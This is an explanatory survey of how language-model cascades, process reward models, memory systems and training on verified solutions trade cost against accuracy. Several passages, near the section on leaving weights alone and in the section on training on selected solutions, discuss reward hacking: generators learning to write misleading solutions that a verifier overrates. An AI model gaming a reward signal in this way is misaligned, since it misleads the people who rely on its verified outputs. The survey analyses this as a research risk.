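In general, a cascade saves money only if the share of questions it keeps is greater than c₁/c₂ (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026, *Conformal Cascade*). In this example, that threshold is 25%.

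### Signals for whole answers

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade of commercial language models that used a trained scorer. The 12 models it compared varied widely in price, with ten million input tokens costing $0.20 on GPT-J and $30 on GPT-4. The scorer was DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any of the 12, trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. An optimiser chose which models to use, in what order, and with what thresholds.

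One task was to read a financial headline and say which way the gold price was moving. The resulting cascade kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if both answers scored too low. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were right on some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong.

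FrugalGPT matched the best single model's accuracy at 98% lower cost on headlines, 73% lower on legal sentences and 59% lower on reading comprehension. None of these tasks requires long chains of reasoning. The scorer also needs labelled examples similar to the questions it will be used on.

On reasoning problems, scorers that read the text did worse than checks for agreement among samples. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used agreement among 20 samples from GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether to call GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much per output token. On GSM8K, these cascades reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for the best cascade that used a trained or prompted text verifier. A vote among three GPT-4 answers scored 95.8%.

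In the paper's best cascades, GPT-3.5 reasoned in ordinary language in some samples and wrote a short program, which a computer then ran, in others. Across six sets of reasoning problems, these cascades averaged about 92.9% accuracy at 40% of the cost of the GPT-4 vote, which averaged 93.1%. A threshold of 50% to 60% agreement usually balanced cost and accuracy well. Higher thresholds mostly sent easy questions to GPT-4 because a few samples disagreed.

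Yue and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the two conflicting answers from GPT-3.5 as hints. This helped slightly on one dataset but greatly lowered accuracy on two others, which is a reason to send the question to the expensive model without the rejected answers.

In *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), the small model checks its own answers to questions that come with a supporting text. It judges several times whether an answer fits the text, and the share of favourable verdicts is the signal for whether to pass the question to a larger model. In one example, a passage dated an emperor's first cup of tea to about 2737 BC. Llama 2 answered that he drank it in 1990, but rejected this answer when asked to check it.

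The check costs about as much as the answer, so it roughly doubles c₁. This mattered little in the experiments, where the large model cost 60 to 200 times as much as the small one. AutoMix cut costs by more than half for comparable performance. It tested both a simple threshold and a router that estimates each model's chance of success. The router can keep a poor answer if the large model would probably fail too.

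Self-checking is much less reliable without a supporting text. *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the cheap model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expensive one, and measured how much Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between them. On MATH500, AutoMix needed 91% of the tokens that Claude would have written alone. Replacing the self-check with scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-weight PRM reduced this to 54%. Three routers given only the question needed 72% to 94%.

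### What the signal has to predict

A signal that reliably finds the cheap model's mistakes can still waste money, because the expensive model may fail on the same questions. Bouchard analyses this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Let a and b be the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. Let R₁ be the signal's AUROC for whether the cheap model is right, and R₂ its AUROC for whether the expensive model would be right. Averaged over every possible share of questions passed on, the cascade's lead over random selection is

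a(1 − a)(R₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(R₂ − ½).

Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time, the expensive model is right 80% of the time, and R₁ is 0.8. If R₂ is 0.6, the lead is 0.24 × 0.3 − 0.16 × 0.1 = 5.6 percentage points. If the signal mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, R₂ may also be 0.8, which would shrink the lead to 2.4 points. The signal still predicts the cheap model's mistakes equally well, but the expensive model also fails on many of the questions passed to it.

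Bouchard tested nine signals on five datasets with a pool of eight models. For the seven signals that estimated confidence in the cheap model's answer, R₁ ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. The signal in the 1,000-question example would have an AUROC of about 0.86, so real cascades will probably have a worse trade-off. Even so, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget.

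Allowing longer chains of three, four or five models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Bouchard then simulated much better signals, with an R₁ of 0.9. With these, a third model helped on four of the five datasets, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, but the gain disappeared when the simulated signal also reflected difficulty shared across models.

### Choosing the threshold

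The simplest way to choose a threshold is to run both models on questions with known answers and try many thresholds. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) did this for grading educational assessments, using a small model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. It tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest that kept Cohen's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. For one small model, no threshold met this target because its stated confidence hardly varied.

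Developers with a fixed budget can set the threshold for calling the large model to fit it. *ReDAct* (2026), a method for agents, picks the threshold whose average number of large-model calls per task on practice runs is closest to a target. This controls the cost but doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

Dou and colleagues set the threshold from an allowed error rate, α. Their method samples 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions with known answers and records the share of wrong samples for each question. It then sets a cutoff q so that this share is at most q for about 1 − α of the questions. For a new question, the method shortlists an answer if the share of samples that disagree with it is at most q. The program keeps the question only if the shortlist contains exactly one answer.

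Suppose 16 samples give A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The share of samples that disagree with each answer is 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, and 0.94 for C and D. With q = 0.5, only A is on the shortlist, so the program returns A. With q = 0.8, B is on it too, so the program passes the question to the expensive model. A smaller error budget raises q, so more questions go to the expensive model.

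If new questions resemble the practice ones, the right answer is missing from a given model's shortlist on at most a fraction α of questions. The chance that a chain of K models settles on a single wrong answer is then at most Kα, or 10% for two models and α = 5%. This bound is an average over all questions, so the error rate on hard ones can be much higher. It does not cover questions on which even the last model's shortlist has several answers. The method also needs a limited set of possible answers.

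The method beat the best ordinary threshold in 49 of 72 combinations of model family and multiple-choice test, although the researchers tuned both the method and the threshold on the test questions. With α = 10%, a cascade of two Llama models kept the first model's answer for 96% of the questions on an easy reading test. It kept none on GPQA Diamond, so it ran both models on every question there.

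*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) also uses practice runs to certify thresholds, here for an agent that runs on a small device and can call a larger model. It tests pairs of settings, one for how long the agent reasons and one for when it calls the larger model. If no pair passes the statistical tests, the agent reasons at full length and never calls the larger model.

### Cascades within one solution

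Passing on a whole question throws away the cheap model's correct steps along with its mistakes. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead makes the decision at every step:

1. The small model drafts the next step.
2. A PRM scores it.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the step stays. Otherwise the large model writes that step.
4. The small model drafts the following step, whichever model wrote the last one.

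Reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD) takes its name from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all, accepting or rejecting them by a rule that preserves the large model's output probabilities. RSD drops that requirement, so it can keep a good step that the large model would rarely have written. It also doesn't run the large model on steps that pass the reward check.

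RSD scored 88.0% on MATH500 with a small model of 7 billion weights, a large model of 72 billion and a PRM of 7 billion. The large model alone scored 85.6% and used nearly 4.4 times as much computation as RSD. A plain vote among 64 solutions from the small model also scored 88.0%, but writing those 64 solutions takes about six times as much computation as writing one with the large model. Across six test sets, RSD averaged 72.7%, the large model 71.8% and the vote 69.8%.

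With a smaller pair of models, of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, the small model wrote every step for 48% of the questions. Accuracy was highest with the threshold at 0.7 and fell slightly at higher thresholds. The PRM's scores mattered, since choosing between the models at random gave the worst results for a similar amount of computation.

Kapoor and colleagues used the same kind of threshold with Qwen and Claude. On MATH500, judging each step with the PRM closed 95% of the gap between the two models with 25% of Claude's usual tokens, less than half of what judging whole solutions required. On the harder AIME problems, the figures were 43% for steps and 81% for whole solutions. These percentages leave out the computation for Qwen and the PRM, so they overstate the total saving.

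A fixed threshold tests only the latest step. If an earlier mistake has ruined the solution, having the large model rewrite the current step is pointless. Kapoor and colleagues built a planner that estimates whether the solution is still correct, has just gone wrong, or is beyond repair. It treats PRM scores as noisy evidence and calls the large model when the likely benefit justifies the cost. This lowered Claude's share of the tokens to 18% on MATH500 and 28% on AIME.

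The large model may also write a step that is no better than the small model's draft. *Arbitrage* (2025) proposes calling the large model only when its step is likely to score higher. Other successors replace the threshold with a trained policy. In *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (2026), a judge scores the sequence of decisions to keep or rewrite steps, so the policy learns from more than the final answer. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) avoids a separate PRM by using signals from inside the models.

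Step-level cascades can also control agents. In *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model with 2 billion weights drafted four possible actions on a website. A commercial model called Jev received the screenshot and estimated the probability that each action was right. The program took the action with the highest probability if that probability was at least 50%, and otherwise called a model with 8 billion weights.

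| Method | Success, new tasks | Steps by 8B | Success, new websites | Steps by 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B model alone | 42.4% | 0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| 8B model alone | 64.4% | 100% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Keep if drafts agree | 56.1% | 33% | 56.9% | 37% |
| PRM for images and text | 63.0% | 36% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 8B model as judge | 65.5% | 23% | 65.1% | 22% |
| Vanguard | 66.5% | 26% | 66.8% | 23% |

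Vanguard's lead over the 8B model was statistically significant on the new websites and on both sets together. The cascade can beat the larger model because the small model's four drafts sometimes include a correct action where the larger model makes a mistake. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, Vanguard's gain closely tracked the small model's coverage (how often at least one of its four drafts was correct) minus the larger model's accuracy. Some of the gain came from Jev, a third model whose judgments depended heavily on the screenshot. Without it, accuracy fell to the 8B model's level or below.

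Jev's probabilities were also well calibrated, which means about 70% of the actions it rated at 70% were right. Calibration makes a threshold easier to reuse. The 50% threshold sent 23% of steps to the larger model on the development data, and Mao and colleagues found nearly the same share on the new tasks and websites.

### Confident wrong answers

A cascade's most serious failure is that a wrong answer with a good score never reaches the expensive model. In the example of 1,000 questions, the program keeps 35 wrong answers, so even a perfect expensive model would raise accuracy to only 96.5%. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), which studies cascades for filtering documents, gives this ceiling as 1 − Γ(1 − Q), where Γ is the share kept and Q is the accuracy on that share.

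Raising the threshold catches some of these mistakes but not the most confident ones. If all five samples give the same wrong answer, their agreement is 100%, and no threshold can catch the mistake without sending every question to the expensive model. Dou and colleagues make the same point about confidence scores in general. Such cases can be common, as in Bahuguna's tests on GPQA Diamond, where even strong agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy.

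More varied samples help somewhat. Yue and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 failed on a hard question, giving it different worked examples often produced the same wrong answer. Asking it to write a program tended to produce a different mistake, so its answers agreed less and the question went to GPT-4.

A separate verifier is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, but it makes errors of its own, and in a step-level cascade the chance of accepting at least one wrong step grows with the number of steps. Suppose the small model gets 10% of its steps wrong and the PRM accepts a fifth of those. Each step then has a 2% chance of being wrong and accepted. If the mistakes are independent, a solution of 18 steps, the average for MATH500 in the RSD experiments, has about a 30% chance of containing at least one accepted mistake.

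Developers can estimate how many wrong answers a cascade keeps by also sending a small random sample of the kept questions to the expensive model. In the example, auditing 5% of these questions would add 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.7 units to the average cost of 11. Comparing the two models' answers would reveal many of the cheap model's confident mistakes, but not those that the expensive model also makes.

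## Why checking answers does not teach the model

With enough samples and a good verifier, a system may solve a problem that its generator usually gets wrong. If the same problem comes up again, the generator is just as likely to get it wrong as before, and the system has to repeat the whole search. Voting, reranking, guided search and cascades all work this way unless developers add something that carries results from one question to the next.

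### A test for persistent learning

Persistent learning is a change, caused by past problems, in how a system handles later ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, gives a formal version. A system has weights θ and a retained state s, which covers everything else it keeps, such as notes or stored examples. After some experience e, an update rule U produces new versions of both:

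(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

If neither the weights nor the stored state changes (θ′ = θ and s′ = s), the system has learned nothing that lasts. A system with fixed weights can still learn by changing s, such as by writing notes that it reads later. Some methods adjust the weights while working on a single question, but this counts as lasting learning only if the system keeps the adjustment afterwards.

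This definition suggests a test:

1. Pose a problem and some close variants many times in fresh sessions, with a small fixed budget such as one sample, and record the success rates.
2. Have the system solve the original problem with heavy checking, such as best-of-64 with a PRM.
3. Pose the problem and its variants again in fresh sessions with the small budget, and compare the success rates.

If the rates change by more than chance, something carried over. The variants help to distinguish a general lesson from a stored answer.

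Suppose a generator adds bags to apples in 30% of its solutions to problems like Lena's. On Monday, a PRM rejects those solutions and the system returns Solution A. On Tuesday, the system gets a version of the problem in which Lena has 3 bags. The generator makes the same mistake in 30% of its solutions, and this time it leads to a wrong answer.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran a similar test with 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Each task had four trials, each in a separate conversation. One agent, based on the model Mistral Large, could search the bank's policies but kept nothing between conversations. It never solved 84 of the tasks, and its success rate stayed flat across the four trials. Another version wrote notes after each conversation and was also given the correct actions when it failed. It solved 9 tasks on the first trial and 23 on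 the fourth.

The researchers work for a company that makes such memory systems, and they ran each condition only once. The flat result is still to be expected, because the first agent could not carry anything forward. The test repeated the same tasks, so it doesn't show how well the notes would help with new kinds of task.

The experiment also shows why the test needs a comparison. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, passed a task again 70% of the time after passing it once, even without any memory. It could already do those tasks, so repeated success alone is not evidence of learning.

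### The argument from statelessness

A system that samples solutions and checks them computes its answer from four things:

a = F(q, θ, φ, ω),

where q is the question with any accompanying text, θ is the generator's weights, φ is the verifier's weights, and ω is the random draws used in sampling. The answer to a later question is F(q₂, θ, φ, ω₂), with new random draws. The earlier question, its answer and its scores appear nowhere in this expression. If θ and φ stay fixed, then

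P(a₂ | q₂, a₁) = P(a₂ | q₂),

so an earlier success cannot affect the later answer. *Memento-Skills* (2026) calls such a system "stateless", because it can draw only on its weights and whatever fits in its context window, the text a model can take in at once.

A PRM's scores can teach the generator, but only if a training program uses them to change θ. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the usual formula for this. Training moves the weights in the direction

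Â · ∇ log π(a | q),

averaged over many solutions. Here π(a | q) is the probability that the generator gives to solution a, ∇ log π(a | q) is the change in the weights that raises it fastest, and Â measures how much better the solution's reward was than the others'. In one common method, Â is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The good solutions get Â = 1 and become more likely, while the bad ones get −1 and become less likely.

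Best-of-four could use exactly the same rewards to choose a solution. It would then discard them, and no weight would change.

### Exceptions

This argument assumes that the generator's weights are fixed, which is true only between releases. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers add new knowledge to deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation. A user may therefore see a problem become easier for the model after an update, but the cause is the new training.

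Developers may also retrain the verifier between uses. Suppose a generator solves a problem 20% of the time, so that eight samples include a right solution 83% of the time. If retraining raises the verifier's chance of choosing a right solution, when there is one, from 50% to 90%, the system's accuracy rises from 42% to 75%. The system has learned something lasting, but a single answer from the generator is still right only 20% of the time.

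A cache stores finished answers and returns them when the same question recurs. It passes the test for an exact repeat and saves nearly all the computation. It fails on variants, since the stored answer for Lena's 2 bags is wrong for 3 bags. It also preserves mistakes, because if the verifier accepted a wrong answer, the cache returns that answer every time the question is repeated.

The most important exception is learning within a context window. Anything written earlier in a session becomes part of q, so a correction near the start can help with a similar problem later. Models differ in how quickly they adapt this way. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights to process each stretch of text several times and refine their internal record of it. On unfamiliar code, models that made one extra pass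 predicted the text as well as an ordinary model with 2.1 times as much context, and models that made three extra passes matched one with 2.39 times as much. But these improvements are in the record of that context, and they disappear if the program discards it when the session ends.

### Repeated costs and missing facts

Without persistent learning, a system must repeat all the work of answering a difficult question each time it is asked. In 2025, that could take several minutes and cost tens of dollars per query. The generator also keeps making the same kinds of errors at the same rate, including those the PRM misses.

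More computation cannot supply a fact that neither the weights nor the input contains. Suppose neither contains any information about a person's birthday, so the model guesses at random among 365 dates. If it samples 64 answers, they will include the right date about 16% of the time, but the model has no basis for choosing it. Its final answer is right one time in 365 on average, however many samples it takes.

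Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that everything a fixed model writes is derived from the question and the information in its weights, and that processing these cannot add information about an arbitrary fact. A verifier can add such information if it learned from other data or can look things up, but then the fact comes from the verifier.

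They also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. o4-mini's accuracy stayed almost the same when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. For GPT-5 mini, the share of wrong answers on one test rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. This was mostly because models attempted more questions. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer on the same test, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined.

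Some models improved by 3 to 5 points on questions that required combining several facts. This fits the usual role of extra computation, which can help a model draw conclusions from what it knows. Methods that only select among a model's outputs are also limited by coverage, which is how often at least one of those outputs is correct.

### Searching each time or training once

Training costs a lot at the start but can make every later answer cheaper. If it costs as much as writing T solutions, and reduces the cost per question from N solutions to m, it pays for itself after

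T / (N − m)

questions. Suppose a system writes 64 solutions per question, training costs as much as 10 million solutions, and one solution from the trained model is as good as the best of 64 from the original. Each question then saves 63 solutions, so training pays off after about 159,000 questions. The result depends on the assumptions:

| Situation | Cost before | Cost after | Questions to break even |
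| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 solutions, then 1 | 64 | 1 | 159,000 |
| Checking each of the 64 costs as much as writing it | 128 | 1 | 79,000 |
| The trained model still needs 8 solutions | 64 | 8 | 179,000 |
| The trained model's solutions are ten times as long | 64 | 10 | 185,000 |
| The system used only 5 solutions to begin with | 5 | 1 | 2,500,000 |

Ten million solutions is a realistic order of magnitude. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, a version that used only reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. Training on a solution takes about three times as much computation as writing it, so writing and training together took as much computation as writing roughly 21 million solutions. At a saving of 63 solutions per question, the training would save as much computation as it used after about 340,000 questions.

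During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with one solution per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting raised it to 86.7%, so answer-time methods can still help after training. Training can also enable a model to solve problems on which searching with the original model would fail, a benefit the break-even formula does not account for.

*HyperAlign* (2026) reports measured times for models that generate images. Its method took 8.83 hours for 1,000 prompts, including 8 hours of training, while two methods that optimised each image separately took 66 and 83 hours. At these rates, the trained method takes less total time than the faster of the two after about 120 prompts.

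Researchers have also estimated how far extra computation at answer time can replace general training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that, in the board game Hex, ten times as much training allowed about a tenfold cut in the computation used during play. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated that language models could usually make up for a tenfold cut in training with 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer. For tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as formal proofs, a millionfold increase in computation per answer might replace a thousandfold or greater increase in training.

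A later comparison on GPQA Diamond fits the estimate for ordinary tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that a model trained with a tenth of the computation used for another model needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300).

Search is a weaker substitute for training on harder problems. In Snell and colleagues' tests, it could not replace training on the hardest ones. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. In that model, extra sampling was better than extra training when the reward model was good and the task was fairly easy, but its advantage shrank as the task got harder.

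Developers who know how they will use a model can plan for both costs. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose the number of weights W, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k together, subject to

6WD ≤ training budget and 2Wk ≤ answering budget.

With an answering budget of 140 billion operations per token, a model with 70 billion weights can write one sample and a model with 1 billion can write 70. The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that it was best to train much smaller models on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. But all the models had fewer than 1 billion weights, and the tasks were simple. The study also measured coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier.

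### Sleep-time compute

Some repeated work can be shared between questions without training. A user may ask many questions about the same document or codebase, and an ordinary system works through that material again for each one. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model study the context before any question arrived and write down conclusions that might be useful. The model then used these notes to answer questions with much less computation.

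One of the test problems describes a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many starting sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Before seeing the question, a model could work out that the second player can force a win when the starting size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. It would then only have to count those sizes to get 809, and could reuse the rule for a different limit.

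On modified versions of grade-school and AIME problems, the method reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens at answer time. Using more compute to write the notes raised accuracy by up to 13% on the grade-school problems and 18% on AIME. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

The calculation counts each token written while a user waits as ten tokens written in advance. Suppose the notes take 20,000 tokens and shorten each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. Each question then saves the equivalent of 8,000 tokens, so the notes save more than they use by the third question. If all tokens counted equally, breaking even would take 25 questions.

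The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the context. When the model had a large budget at answer time, working directly on the question was sometimes slightly better, perhaps because the notes included distracting material. A false conclusion in shared notes can also affect the answer to every later question about that context.

Sleep-time compute is a limited exception to statelessness. The saved notes are part of the retained state s, and they change the system's answers only for later questions about the same material.

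### Advantages of leaving the weights alone

A model whose weights never change cannot forget what it has learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that forgetting can be serious. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

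When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. How much the model forgot depended mainly on how the researchers trained it on the later facts, and some traces of the earlier facts remained even when it could no longer answer questions about them. Better training methods may reduce this forgetting. But the original model scored 91%, under more lenient grading, when the prompt included the fact.

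Changes outside the weights are also easier to undo. If a new PRM starts rejecting good solutions, developers can switch back to the old one without affecting the generator. They can also restore an earlier copy of a trained generator, but then they lose everything else it has learned since. Tablan and colleagues point out that each weight update also requires new evaluations and safety checks.

Finally, a fixed generator cannot learn to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-64 can make a misleading solution at most 64 times as likely to be returned as it would be with a single sample, and each new question starts from the generator's original probabilities. Training updates, however, compound. If each of ten updates doubled the probability of a rare kind of misleading solution, that kind would become 1,024 times as common.

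For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1 on reasoning tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes a passage claiming that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". That seems too strong, since DeepSeekMath-V2 later improved through training against a learned verifier, although its developers had to keep improving the verifier too. When the generator's weights are fixed, a PRM can still choose a wrong solution that it overrates, but the generator doesn't become more likely to write similar ones.

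## Ways to make checked reasoning last

A system can preserve what it learns from checked solutions in two ways. It can save lessons as text and read them later, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged, or a training program can use the solutions to update those weights. Both also make the verifier's mistakes last longer, because a wrong verdict in best-of-N spoils one answer, while a stored lesson or weight update based on that verdict can affect many later ones.

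### Written memory

Most memory systems repeat four steps:

1. **Solve:** The generator attempts a problem, with any relevant notes in its input.
2. **Judge:** A verifier, a software test or the task environment decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. **Write:** A language model reads the attempt and the verdict and writes a short lesson.
4. **Retrieve:** When a similar problem arrives, a program finds the lesson and adds it to the generator's input.

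Suppose a PRM flags the first step of Solution B, which adds bags to apples. The lesson might be "If every bag holds the same number, multiply that number by the number of bags." Unlike a stored answer, the lesson could also help when Lena has 3 bags.

Reflexion (2023) had an agent comment on its own attempts to improve on the same task. Tablan and colleagues describe how later systems carried lessons from one task to another. ExpeL collects these lessons during a training phase, and ReasoningBank (2025) draws general strategies from both successes and failures, with a language model as the judge.

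Three other methods from 2025 differ mainly in how they write and update the notes. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model keeps a running document of useful strategies and code. ACE makes small edits to such a document, because rewriting the whole document each time can erase details. In Training-Free GRPO, the model compares several attempts at the same problem and writes down what separated the good ones from the bad.

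*Memory as Belief* (2026) includes the instructions for a similar comparison. The model receives several attempts at one problem, labelled as successes or failures, and must write rules that would help with similar problems, leaving out specific answers. If every attempt failed, the model may write only a warning or a check to perform, which keeps it from recommending a method that has never worked. But the model must accept the labels as correct, so a wrong label can still produce a wrong rule.

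*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its own products. The system writes one to three lessons per attempt, merges similar ones into guidelines, and records how many lessons each guideline combines. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 9.5 percentage points without changing its weights.

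### Too many notes and wrong lessons

Notes take up space in the input every time the model uses them. If each guideline took 40 tokens, all 191 would add 7,640 tokens to every call. Jayaram and colleagues found that a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines, but that the best amount of memory depended on the model.

Retrieving only a few notes saves space but can bring up the wrong ones. If Lena has 2 bags and buys 2 more, a search based on similar wording might retrieve the lesson about multiplying, although you add to find the number of bags. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has the model record when a lesson applies, when it doesn't, and the evidence for it from the original attempt.

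The memory system MEMCON, from *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), uses the success or failure of each task to learn when to retrieve notes, how many to use, and when to merge or delete them. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised average success on six tests by 2.6 to 4.2 points over an earlier memory system and used 11% to 24% fewer input tokens.

Wrong lessons are harder to deal with. If a judge assesses 90% of attempts correctly and each attempt produces one lesson, about 19 of 191 lessons are based on a wrong verdict. A model can also draw a bad lesson from a correct verdict, for example by crediting a success to an irrelevant action.

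Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such an error can persist after the note that introduced it is deleted. An agent follows a bad rule, the system stores a separate record of what it did, and the model later derives the same rule from that record. The researchers found links between old and new lessons that fit this explanation, but these links do not prove that one caused the other.

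The Anti-Persistence method keeps records of past attempts but no general lessons. For each new task, it retrieves relevant records and either shows them directly or has a model write guidance, which it discards afterwards. It learns from past results which of the two to do. The table gives success rates on new tasks, averaged over three tests of agents, which are ALFWorld, WebShop and one set in simulated science experiments.

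| Method | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Reflexion | 38.3% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| ExpeL | 16.7% | 56.0% | 62.2% |
| Stored attempts | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Stored attempts and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

Nearly every kind of memory helped, but Llama, the weakest model, did worse with ExpeL than with no memory. Stored attempts worked better than stored lessons for all three models. Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, though its advantage almost disappeared with Gemma. Anti-Persistence can still repeat mistakes in the stored attempts. In these tests, the environment reported whether a task had succeeded, but a system that relies on a PRM to judge mathematical solutions would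 have less reliable records.

### Training on selected solutions

Expert iteration is the simplest way to put checked solutions into the weights. The generator writes many solutions, a verifier selects the good ones, and developers train the generator to imitate them. They then repeat the process with the improved generator. STaR, a well-known version from 2022, selects solutions whose final answers are correct.

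What the generator learns depends on what the verifier accepts. Suppose it writes solutions like A, B and C to the apple problem 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and training makes it reproduce the accepted mix exactly. If the verifier only checks final answers against a key, A and B pass, so after one round the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. Further rounds leave B's flawed method at 33%, because every solution now ends in the right answer.

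A PRM that accepts 90% of A, 30% of B and 10% of C would raise A's share to 84% after one round and 95% after two. But if the PRM always accepted another flawed method, that method's frequency relative to A would grow by 11% each round and nearly triple after ten.

Expert iteration also learns nothing from problems that the generator never solves. Search can help find solutions for the generator to imitate, but DeepSeek had trouble making this work. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, to find answers, then trained both the generator and the value model on the results and repeated the process. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, which left it stuck on poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to keep improving the generator.

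### Step scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning can use failures as well as successes. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. But it gives every step in an attempt the same credit, and if all the attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from their outcomes.

Step scores can fill this gap. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, present DM-PRM, which uses the commercial model Jev as a PRM without any extra training. Jev reads a record of an agent's attempt and estimates, for each step, the probability that it made progress towards the goal. DM-PRM converts this probability p into a credit

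c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in all attempts at the task. It then adds w · c to the usual reward signal for the step, where w sets how much the step scores count.

Suppose every attempt at a household task fails, and the step scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Opening a fridge that might contain the needed object scores 0.8 and gets a credit of +2. Repeating an action that had no effect scores 0.05 and gets −1. The agent can therefore learn which steps were useful before it completes the task. This matters most at the start of training, when all eight attempts failed for 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

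Fan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They added DM-PRM to GRPO and also to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already credit steps separately by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
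| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The improvement was largest for GRPO, which does not itself assign credit to individual steps. Scoring cost less than $20 per training run, and the trained agent keeps the improvement without Jev.

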